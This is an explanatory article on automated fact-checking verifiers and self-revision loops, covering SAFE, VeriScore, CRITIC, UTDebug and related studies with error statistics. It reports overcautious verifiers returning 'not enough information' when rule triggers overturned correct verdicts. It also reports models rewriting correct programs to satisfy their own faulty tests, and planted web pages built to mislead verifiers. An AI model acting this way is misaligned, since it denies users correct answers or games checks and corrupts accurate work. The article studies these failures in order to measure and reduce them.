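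Splitting a text into claims and retrieving evidence for them can both introduce errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked a model-written biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that named Taylor Hackford as director of *The Devil's Advocate*. If splitting reduces this to "Taylor Hackford directed the film", no query can find the right film. If the verifier retrieves only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, it finds nothing about the director and rejects a true claim that the film's own page would have confirmed.

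The pages a search returns depend on the search product. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that the links in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its results, overlapped by less than 50% with the top ten ordinary results. Someone who checks a claim through an AI Overview may therefore judge it on different pages from someone who uses the ordinary results.

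Two verifiers can disagree even when they check the same claims against the same evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) took 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool and had two programs judge whether the Reddit comments supported them. One program found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other found 11.0%, but both programs found the same claim unsupported in only 8.7% of cases.

### SAFE and its successors

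The best-known system of this kind is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes its four steps. A model splits a long answer into individual facts, rewrites each so it makes sense alone, drops any that are irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with up to five rounds of Google searches. The score is the share of supported facts among those judged either supported or unsupported.

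VentureBeat reported that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts and cost a twentieth as much. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample was typical, SAFE was wrong on at least 7% of the facts and the raters on at least 21%. The SAFE paper called this performance "superhuman", but the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the term might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. DeepMind's researchers cautioned that SAFE's verdicts show whether Google's results support a fact, not whether it is true, and that a search may find little in expert fields such as law and medicine.

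Later tests were less favorable to SAFE. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access judge 786 facts from biographies, and SAFE matched the majority on 84.5%. A simpler method, which checked Wikipedia first and ran one Google search for whatever Wikipedia didn't support, matched the majority on 89.3%. SAFE's extra searches often repeated earlier results, and the short extracts it read lacked context. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), critics also found that SAFE's relevance filter threw out many claims that a search could have checked.

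Its successors have mostly tried to fix these faults. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and FIRE decides after each search whether it needs another. VeriFastScore trains one model to extract and judge all the claims together. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) explains, gives the verifier longer passages because search extracts are often too short. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, present a system that groups related claims so that one search can serve several. They compared it with earlier ones on claims that people had labelled:

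| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | none | 42.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% |

The search counts are averages over this set and a second one. The comparison comes from EAVer's own developers, but even their system passes more than a third of the unsupported claims.

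A false acceptance rate of 65% is compatible with 84% agreement when most claims are true. Suppose an answer contains 200 claims, 180 right and 20 wrong. A verifier that accepts all the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones gives the correct verdict on 187, or 93.5%. The agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a verifier catches errors, which is usually the reason for running it.

### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in hand

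The Labor Day error, in which a model reasoned correctly and then entered the wrong verdict, comes from an experiment designed to separate search errors from errors of judgment. Pavlíček and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 to check 293 claims. Some came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which contain claims people wrote using Wikipedia, and the rest came from AVeriTeC, which collects real-world claims with evidence from the web.

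In the first round, the model searched small stores that held only the passages human annotators had marked as evidence. One search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and it had the complete evidence for 56 of those.

The most common error was excessive caution. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and for 33 of these it had all the evidence. In 15 of the 33, the answer came from the model. For example, it did not conclude that a film described as science fiction wasn't a horror film, which is defensible because a film can be both. In the other 18, the model reached a verdict, but the system's safety rules overturned it. One rule required an extra check for any claim containing a reporting verb, and it was wrongly triggered by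 the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states". That rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct.

The second round used the same claims with much larger collections, about 21 million Wikipedia passages and 72,768 archived web documents. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC, and the errors moved:

| Errors on claims that had evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
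|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence lost when choosing passages | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Evidence in hand, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The last kind of error is harder to interpret in the full collections. For AVeriTeC, it means only that the model received some passage from every page the annotators had cited, and that passage may not have been the relevant one.

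Searching more did not make up the loss. An agent that chose its own searches used about nine times as many model calls as a single search. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 54.2%, against 55.7% for the single search, a difference that could be due to chance. These results come from one small model, and the researchers had used the original 293 claims while developing the system, so the percentages won't carry over to the search products people use. The shift in where the errors arise is more likely to carry over. Fixing an error requires better search if the page is missing, or a better reader if the verifier misread what it had.

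### Stale pages and unread pages

Walters and colleagues studied an easily overlooked reading failure by collecting 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for or what a drug label warns of. A model relying on memory tends to give the old answer. Search helped a great deal, and Luna answered 93.5% of open questions correctly using its own web search.

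Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of its searches and relied instead on snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each link. The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten saved results for each fact. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports facts, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%, respectively. Luna skipped the pages in only 9.9% of searches in this setting, so skipping pages seems to depend on the product around the model as well as on the model.

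Models may skip pages more often on hard questions, so these rates alone don't show that reading would have helped. A smaller test on 50 sports claims does show this. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page among the search results, and never when the researchers gave it the same page directly. The smaller qwen3-8b's errors fell only from 16 in 49 to 8, so some models give the old answer even when the page they are given contains the new one.

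Users can easily check an answer by opening the page it cites. When the researchers asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. Opening the link would have exposed most of the outdated answers, but not the PayPal error, because the cited article did name Chriss. For facts that change, users also have to check the page's date.

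### What a supporting page is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much a supporting page should raise confidence in a claim. Suppose 700 of 1,000 similar claims are true, and a search finds a supporting page for 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Then 630 true claims and 90 false claims have a supporting page, so a claim with a supporting page is true with probability 630/720, or 0.875, up from 0.7.

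A second page adds as much evidence as the first if it is independent, meaning that someone gathered its information separately. Such a page appears for 90% of the remaining 630 true claims and 30% of the remaining 90 false ones, leaving 567 true claims and 27 false ones, so the probability that a claim is true rises to about 0.95. If the second page is a copy of the first, it appears for all 720 claims, and the probability stays at 0.875. If a user can't tell which it is and there is an even chance that it is a copy, the probability is about 0.91.

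A page's value as evidence for a claim depends on how often searches also turn up support for false claims, which can be very often. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs to three search engines, three language models and three AI summaries. When the systems gave a definite answer, they were right 73% to 79% of the time. The correct answer to 69% of the questions was yes, so a system that always said yes would have scored almost as well.

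Search results were less reliable for the other 31% of questions, where the correct answer was "no". Someone who took the first search result with a definite answer would have been right on more than 88% of the "yes" questions, but on only 32% to 45% of the "no" questions. Taking a majority of the first three definite results barely helped with the "no" questions. In the example above, these rates would raise the probability from 0.7 to between 0.75 and 0.8, well short of 0.875. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages more readily support a claim than contradict it. A model derived the correct answers from passages that people had rated as relevant, and human reviewers checked only samples, so some of the "no" labels may be wrong, but the gap is too wide for a few wrong labels to explain.

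### Copies that look like confirmation

Copies are common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. Most of the pairs they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated columns. The true share is higher, because their program compares wording and missed all 600 articles that three language models had reworded.

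To test whether verifiers notice false claims, they also invented 80 about people who don't exist, so that the supplied reports were the only evidence. They then asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
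| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Identical copies had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted the claim every time it was given three rewordings. It also overcorrected in response to the note. Three copies of one story should count as much as one report, which it accepted 64% of the time, but with the note it accepted none. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they were not detecting lies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also reports that an instruction about shared sources can weaken evidence that isn't a copy. None of the four models is a current leader, and newer ones may do better.

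Repetition can even outweigh a source's credibility. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which 13 open-weight models preferred more credible sources, but repeating a claim reversed that preference. Answers from several AI systems call for the same caution. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a search tool may provide much less independent information than their three answers suggest.

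### Model-written and planted pages

Language models write a growing share of the pages that a search returns. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million web pages and estimated that about 24% of pages online in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, and it was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

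AI search tools regularly cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of these tools. Of the cited pages that a detector could analyse, it classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures are probably higher, since the same detector missed about 31% of articles from websites known for publishing AI text. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites another study, which used questions about topics such as health and money. In that study, Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for their search rank.

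A page written by a language model can be accurate, but it may not be independent of the answer being checked. If a model has picked up a common misconception, a page by the same model, or by another trained on the same texts, is likely to repeat it. If the search returns that page, a separate source will seem to confirm the model's mistake.

Planted pages are worse, because someone has written them to make a false claim look true. Suppose a campaign makes supporting pages appear for 90% of false claims, the same rate as for true ones. In the earlier example, 630 true claims and 270 false ones would then have supporting pages. The probability that a claim with a supporting page is true would stay at 0.7, so finding the page provides no evidence. If the model then changes a correct answer to match the page, searching has made its answer worse.

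None of these audits counts planted pages among real search results. The closest measurement is a simulation by Metales and colleagues, who inserted invented claims into 15,084 real news articles. When the verifier, phi4, was given every article, it accepted between 57% and 67% of the invented claims. When a filter kept only one article from each group of suspected copies, phi4 accepted 9% of the invented claims spread by plain copying, 14% of those spread by rewriting, and 34% when the rewrites added made-up details. The filter also lowered phi4's acceptance rate for true claims by 2.4 percentage points. It does not protect against several outlets that agree on a false claim and each write their own story.

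### Missing and disputed evidence

A search that finds no supporting page is strong evidence against a claim only if a true claim of that kind would probably have left a trace online. With the figures above, no page appears for 70 of the 700 true claims and 210 of the 300 false ones, so an empty search lowers the probability that a claim is true from 0.7 to 0.25. For an obscure subject, a supporting page might appear for only 10% of true claims and 3% of false ones. Finding one would still raise the probability to about 0.89, but finding none would lower it only to 0.68.

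Verifiers are poor at recognising when evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues included 65 claims that annotators had marked as undecidable from Wikipedia. The system gave the right verdict on 49 of them when it searched the small stores, which often held nothing on the subject. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it found related pages and was right on only 14. In nearly all the wrong verdicts, it declared the claim supported or refuted. The researchers did not check whether those verdicts were justified, so a few may be more accurate than the annotators' labels.

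On disputed claims, a search may find plenty of evidence on both sides. AVeriTeC has a separate label for conflicting evidence, and the system of Pavlíček and colleagues failed on all six claims with that label, even with the small stores. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Liu and colleagues, citing the same line of research, add that reasoning and web search were not enough without evidence selected for the purpose. Such ratings also involve judgement, since two careful people could agree on every fact behind a claim and still choose neighbouring ratings. A search can settle narrower questions, such as what figure an agency published or what a politician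 said on a given day, and leave the rating to the reader.

### When a record comes close to settling a claim

Some sources almost never contain false claims of a certain kind. Suppose an official register confirms 99% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones. Of the 1,000 claims in the example, it would confirm, on average, 693 true ones and 0.3 false ones, so a confirmed claim would be true with probability above 0.999. One such page is stronger evidence than any number of news reports that may share a source.

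A record deserves this weight only as evidence of what it records. Walters and colleagues took their financial facts from companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, and many of their medical facts from drug labels at the Food and Drug Administration. A filing establishes what revenue a company reported, but an auditor might later find that the figure was false. A drug label establishes which warnings the regulator requires, but not whether the drug has other dangers. The record must also be the current version, unlike the old article on PayPal's site, and someone must have kept it up to date, which had not happened with the archive catalogue that still listed the documents lost in a flood.

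A complete record can also settle negative claims, which ordinary search handles badly. If a drug isn't on a full, current list of approved drugs, it has no approval, but failing to find it on ten web pages is very weak evidence of that. The verifier still has to open the record and read it correctly, and drug labels have long sections that take medical knowledge to interpret. The models in Walters and colleagues' tests failed most often on sports, even though a footballer's club is usually in the first line of his Wikipedia page.

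## How wrong verdicts change the revised answer

In the examples so far, a wrong verdict misled whoever read it but left the answer unchanged. In a revision loop, the model rewrites every answer the verifier rejects, so a false rejection can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A false acceptance only leaves a wrong answer in place. Revision improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

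### Accuracy after one revision

The result of one round depends on five rates:

- *a* is the share of first answers that are right.
- *r* is the false rejection rate.
- *f* is the false acceptance rate.
- *k* is the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer after the verifier rejects it.
- *d* is the chance that a right answer survives revision after the verifier rejects it.

A right answer stays right if the verifier accepts it, which has probability 1 − *r*, or if the verifier rejects it and it survives, which has probability *rd*. A wrong answer becomes right only if the verifier rejects it and revision repairs it, which has probability (1 − *f*)*k*. The accuracy after one round is therefore

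*a*(1 − *r* + *rd*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*k*.

This is higher than *a* only if the repairs outnumber the losses:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*k* > *ar*(1 − *d*).

Suppose *r* = 0.1, *f* = 0.3, *k* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time and 1,000 from one that is right 90% of the time.

| | First answers 80% right | First answers 90% right |
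|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the verifier rejects | 80 | 90 |
| Right answers that revision spoils | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong answers that the verifier rejects | 140 | 70 |
| Wrong answers that revision repairs | 70 | 35 |
| Accuracy after revision | 82.2% | 88.1% |

The verifier has the same error rates in both columns, but revision raises the weaker model's accuracy and lowers the stronger model's. The stronger model starts with more right answers that revision can spoil and only half as many wrong ones that it can fix. With these rates, revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the initial accuracy is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.06), or about 85%.

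*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for any model call that may change an answer. For revision to raise accuracy from an initial 75%, the share of wrong answers it repairs must be more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. At an initial 95%, it must be more than 19 times as large, so if revision spoils more than about 5% of the right answers, accuracy falls even if every wrong answer is repaired.

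If the verifier never rejects a right answer, then *r* = 0 and revision can't lower accuracy, however many wrong answers the verifier accepts. So only false rejections can make revision lower accuracy, though someone deciding whether to trust an answer worries mainly about false acceptances.

### Strong and weak models in practice

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted the answers that 29 open-weight models repaired and spoiled when they revised their work without tools. Two cases show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, tested on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and Llama 3.1 70B, tested on yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ, each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers and the 70B model only 5.4%. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%,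 while the 70B model's fell by 1.1 percentage points from about 89%.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark in materials science, reports that when five models reviewed their own answers, they changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and 233 wrong answers to right ones. In about 70% of the 342 cases, the model had reported an error in an answer that had none. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, where most first answers were right, and by 1.1% on hard ones.

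The formula holds the other rates fixed as *a* rises, but those rates may change too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to repair, which would lower *k*. In its tests, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), by contrast, the stronger reasoning models gained more from revision. The models wrote logic programs to solve puzzles and other reasoning problems, and their average success rate rose from 54.6% without revision to 78.0% with it. A high starting accuracy makes revision riskier, but the other rates have to be measured for each model.

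These rates also depend on how the system asks for a revision. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same first answers to BoolQ. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the most neutral one lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change increased the number of right answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

More rounds don't remove the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) calculates how the chance of a right answer to a single question changes over repeated rounds if the chances of repairing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one stay the same. With the rates in the example, the chance of a right answer approaches 85% wherever it starts, so the weaker model slowly improves and the stronger one slowly gets worse. This assumes that the model reconsiders every answer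 in every round. A loop that stops when the verifier accepts an answer also keeps the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

### CRITIC with and without its tools

In CRITIC, an early revision loop (Gou et al., 2023), the model rewrites its answer using the question, the old answer and a critique based on the tool's result. The loop stops when the critique lists no faults or after a set number of rounds.

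For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics problems, the model wrote its answer as a Python program, and an interpreter returned either an error message or the computed value. The model itself had to judge from the tool's output whether its answer was right.

The table shows the share of mathematics problems that two OpenAI models of the time solved. SVAMP contains short word problems, and TabMWP contains problems about tables. The last column shows an oracle setting, in which the researchers used the answer key to pick out the wrong answers and had the model revise only those.

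| Model and problems | First answer | Revised without the interpreter | Revised with the interpreter | Only wrong answers revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| ChatGPT, TabMWP | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1% | 68.3% | 72.2% | 77.4% |
| text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 91.0% |
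| text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6% | 84.9% | 87.6% | 95.0% |

Gou and colleagues concluded that feedback from tools is crucial. Their results on factual questions support this. ChatGPT's average score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose by 7.7 points with search and by only 2.3 without it. Their mathematics results support it less, since most of ChatGPT's gain on GSM8K and TabMWP came without the interpreter. A search can supply a fact that the model lacks, but an interpreter only runs the program the model wrote, so it can't reveal that the model misread the question.

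In a third task, text-davinci-003 had to make text less offensive, and revising with a tool cut its rate of toxic outputs from 21.0% to 4.5%. This result is harder to interpret because the same program, Google's Perspective API, supplied the feedback and scored the final text.

According to an appendix, ChatGPT's first answers were wrong on 363 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Revision corrected 117 of these (32.2%) and made 41 of the 956 right answers wrong, so accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2%. If these rates stayed the same for a stronger model, revision would lower accuracy once initial accuracy exceeded about 88%. Revision corrected more than half of the implausible outputs, such as a negative number where none made sense, but only 27% of the ordinary reasoning errors, which were by far the most common kind.

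### What the oracle gap measures

With text-davinci-003 on SVAMP, revision lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 80.7%, but the oracle setting raised it to 91.0%. The 10.3-point gap comes from not knowing which answers were wrong. It includes right answers that the model made wrong and wrong answers that it could have corrected but failed to flag.

The gap between the oracle and ordinary settings consists of spoiled right answers and missed repairs, and the published totals give only a range for each. Revision repaired wrong answers amounting to 7.0 points in the oracle setting, while accuracy fell by 3.3 points in the ordinary setting. If the model could repair the same answers in the ordinary setting and flagged all of them, it must have spoiled right answers amounting to 10.3 points. If it flagged none of them, it spoiled 3.3 points of right answers. Revision therefore spoiled between about 4%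 and 12% of the right answers. For ChatGPT on GSM8K, the counts in the appendix allow a closer estimate. The gap there is about 75 problems, of which 41 are spoiled answers and about 34 are missed repairs.

Reitich applies similar reasoning to a test of GPT-4 by Jie Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 first solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems. After it reviewed its own answers, it had 183 right, while the oracle setting gave 195. Since only 9 answers were wrong at the start, the review must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. The totals don't show whether it corrected any wrong answers.

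A gain in the oracle setting does not show that revision would help a user who has no answer key. With both error rates at zero, the formula becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, which cannot be lower than *a*. Even random changes to the wrong answers would produce a gain if a few happened to be right. Gou and colleagues compared their oracle setting with a method that generated new answers from scratch and used the key to select the best. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average accuracy was 52.5% at first, 61.6% with the best of several new answers, and 64.9% with oracle revision. Selecting from new answers, without any critique, therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain from oracle revision.

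The gap between the oracle score and 100% shows how often the model fails to repair a wrong answer. It can be so large that even a perfect verifier would not help much. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that two models repaired only about 17% of their wrong answers under oracle guidance, about half the 33% that random guessing would have achieved.

The answer key can also be wrong. Gou and colleagues examined CRITIC's failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages, and traced 49% of the failures to reference answers that were ambiguous, incorrect or out of date. An oracle that used such a key would send some right answers back for revision.

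### Repairing code with the model's own tests

Many coding agents repair a program until it passes tests they wrote themselves. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares this with repair based on a benchmark's own tests. Each model wrote a program and ten tests for it, and could revise the program up to twice if a test failed. The researchers ran every model both with a bare notice that the program had failed and with a notice that also gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. The table shows how many programs passed HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions with extended tests.

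| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests, with details | Own tests, failure notice only | Own tests, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% |

Every model improved when it revised its programs using the benchmark's tests, but got worse when it used tests it had written itself, mainly because those tests rejected correct programs. About 90% of the expected outputs GPT-4o wrote were right, but one wrong output among ten tests is enough to reject a correct program, and only 59% of its test sets had no wrong outputs. On these basic problems, a program that failed the model's own tests was more often right than wrong.

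Detailed feedback made the losses larger because it included the wrong expected output. A model told only that its program failed may review the program and leave it unchanged, but a model given a specific expected output tends to change the program to produce it. This lowers *d*, the chance that a correct program stays correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 2.4 points with a bare failure notice and 9.7 with details.

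Starting accuracy mattered here too. On LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming competitions, revision with detailed feedback lowered GPT-4o's success on easy problems from 89.3% to 87.4%, but raised it from 33.1% to 38.3% on medium ones and from 6.0% to 8.6% on hard ones. Chen and colleagues explain that when most programs are wrong, a failed test is more likely to mean the program has a real fault. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, got worse at all three difficulty levels.

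Chen and colleagues had more success when they withheld the test's verdict and expected output. The model saw only the values of the program's variables at each stage of a run and had to find any mistake by following them. All four models made small gains on LiveCodeBench after two rounds, between 0.5 and 1.6 points, but Llama 3 70B lost 1.6 points on MBPP+, another set of basic problems.

Extra material in the prompt can also lead a model to break a correct program that no test has rejected. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that a Mistral model had written for the same task, Llama broke 100.

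### Safeguards against faulty tests

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) describes UTDebug, a program repair system designed to work with tests that may be wrong. The model works out each test's expected output eight times, and the system keeps the test only if more than half of the results agree. The system also accepts a change to the program only if the new version passes more of the tests overall. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

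The researchers removed each safeguard in turn, using Qwen2.5 7B on 325 faulty programs that models had written. They also compared randomly written tests with tests from a model they had trained to find inputs that expose a fault.

| System | Programs repaired, random tests | Programs repaired, trained test writer |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Without going back | 32.6% | 34.4% |
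| Without the vote on outputs | 30.8% | 26.2% |

The vote mattered more than going back, especially with the trained test writer, because inputs that expose a fault are often unusual, which makes their correct outputs hard to predict. Without the vote, the trained writer's tests were worse than the random ones.

On 170 programs with subtler faults, Qwen2.5 32B repaired 32.9% by criticising them without any tests, but only 22.9% with random tests, because faulty programs can easily pass random tests and be wrongly accepted. With the trained test writer, it repaired 45.3%. Every program in these experiments was faulty at the start (*a* = 0 in the formula), so the results measure how well UTDebug repairs wrong programs but not how often it would damage right ones.

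Going back to the earlier answer also fails if the tests contain the same mistake as the revision. Suppose a model writes a correct leap-year program and three tests. The tests correctly count 2024 as a leap year and 2023 as a common year, but they wrongly count 1900 as a leap year. The correct program passes two tests, while a faulty revision that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes all three. A system that prefers the program with more passes would replace the correct program with the faulty one. Adding a correct test for 1800 would give each program three passes, so the system would keep the original.

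### A placebo for repair feedback

Even when a verdict is right, the accompanying feedback may not help the model repair its answer. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested this on 290 cases in which a small code model (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) had already failed a task eight times. Each condition allowed four new attempts per case, and a solution had to pass both the tests used for feedback and a hidden set. Since all the earlier programs had failed the benchmark's tests, the experiment measures only how feedback affects repair.

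| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| The failed program and facts from the tests it failed | 26 |
| Facts from the failed tests only | 15 |
| The failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| The failed program only | 8 |

The generic advice was a placebo, with the same layout and number of points as the test facts but nothing about the task. The test facts led to 26 solutions and the placebo to 11, so the content of the facts seems to have mattered. But the full feedback did no better than a fresh start. If it were compared only with showing the failed program, the test facts would appear to more than triple the number of solutions, when they may only have offset the harm of showing that program.

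Showing the program also made the prompt about three times as long, which may have caused some of the harm. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better than the real facts. Larger models may also make better use of detailed feedback, as GPT-4 did in Blocksworld when the checker identified the first mistake in its plan. A fresh start is still the right comparison for any repair method, because it takes no more compute and doesn't depend on the feedback.

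### Checking steps while the model writes

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check a model's work before the model reaches an answer. While the model writes a mathematical derivation, a separate program picks out each finished equation and computes both sides for sample values of the variables. If the two sides differ, the system deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty line, adds a short note that gives the two values, and lets the model continue. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, and the system interrupts at most three times per question.

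The researchers tested three open-weight models on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 6.0 points |

Accuracy hardly changed among answers the checker did not flag, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the gains. Most of Qwen3-30B's improvement came from problems it solved on some attempts but not others. The checks helped it avoid slips on problems it could already solve.

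The checker found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. It also interrupted many derivations that would have reached the right answer. It flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, but at most about 27% of all its answers can have been both flagged and wrong. About half of the flagged answers would therefore have been right anyway, perhaps because the model would have corrected the slip later. Accuracy still rose, so most of these answers must have stayed right after the interruption. The note prompts the model to redo one line, which puts less of a right answer at risk than a request to rewrite the whole solution.

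The checker tests each equation by itself, so it can wrongly reject one that holds only under the problem's assumptions. For example, √(*x*²) = *x* is true if the problem states that *x* is positive, but a checker that tries negative values will find that the two sides differ. It also can't detect when the model has misread the problem and correctly solved the wrong one.

### When to accept a revision

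The simplest way to reduce the harm from false rejections is to check the new version as well, and to restore the original if the new version fails. In the earlier example with 90% initial accuracy, revision spoiled 54 right answers and repaired 35 wrong ones. Suppose the verifier has the same error rates on the new versions, independently of its first verdicts. It then accepts about 16 of the 54 spoiled answers and about 31 of the 35 repaired ones. Revision now raises the number of right answers from 900 to 915, and the initial accuracy at which it breaks even rises from about 85% to about 95%.

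The table compares this rule with the alternatives for the same 1,000 questions.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Replace every answer that the verifier rejects | 881 | 119 | 0 |
| Replace it only if the new version passes | 915 | 85 | 0 |
| Give no answer if the verifier rejects it | 810 | 30 | 160 |

The third rule depends heavily on the two verdicts being independent. If a faulty test caused the first rejection and the model rewrote its program to pass that test, the second check will accept the now-incorrect program almost every time. The second check should therefore include something the model did not see when it revised its answer.

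*CyberCorrect* (2026) also stores earlier versions of an answer so it can restore them, and it stops when the answers stop improving or start alternating. Its corrections made the answer worse in 8.2% of cases, compared with 22.7% for simple retrying.

Another rule is to keep the original whenever the evidence is unclear. Elimelech and colleagues keep every equation that their checker can't evaluate in time, and correct only those that definitely fail. But a system can be too cautious. In one of Zhang's tests, the system kept a model's first answer unless the model's review included an explicit request to change it. The model had 533 of 1,319 answers right before the review and the same 533 afterwards, so the second call only added computation.

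A system can also decide in advance which answers to revise. Zhang trained small programs to make this choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it isn't clear from the records that every program was tested on new questions.

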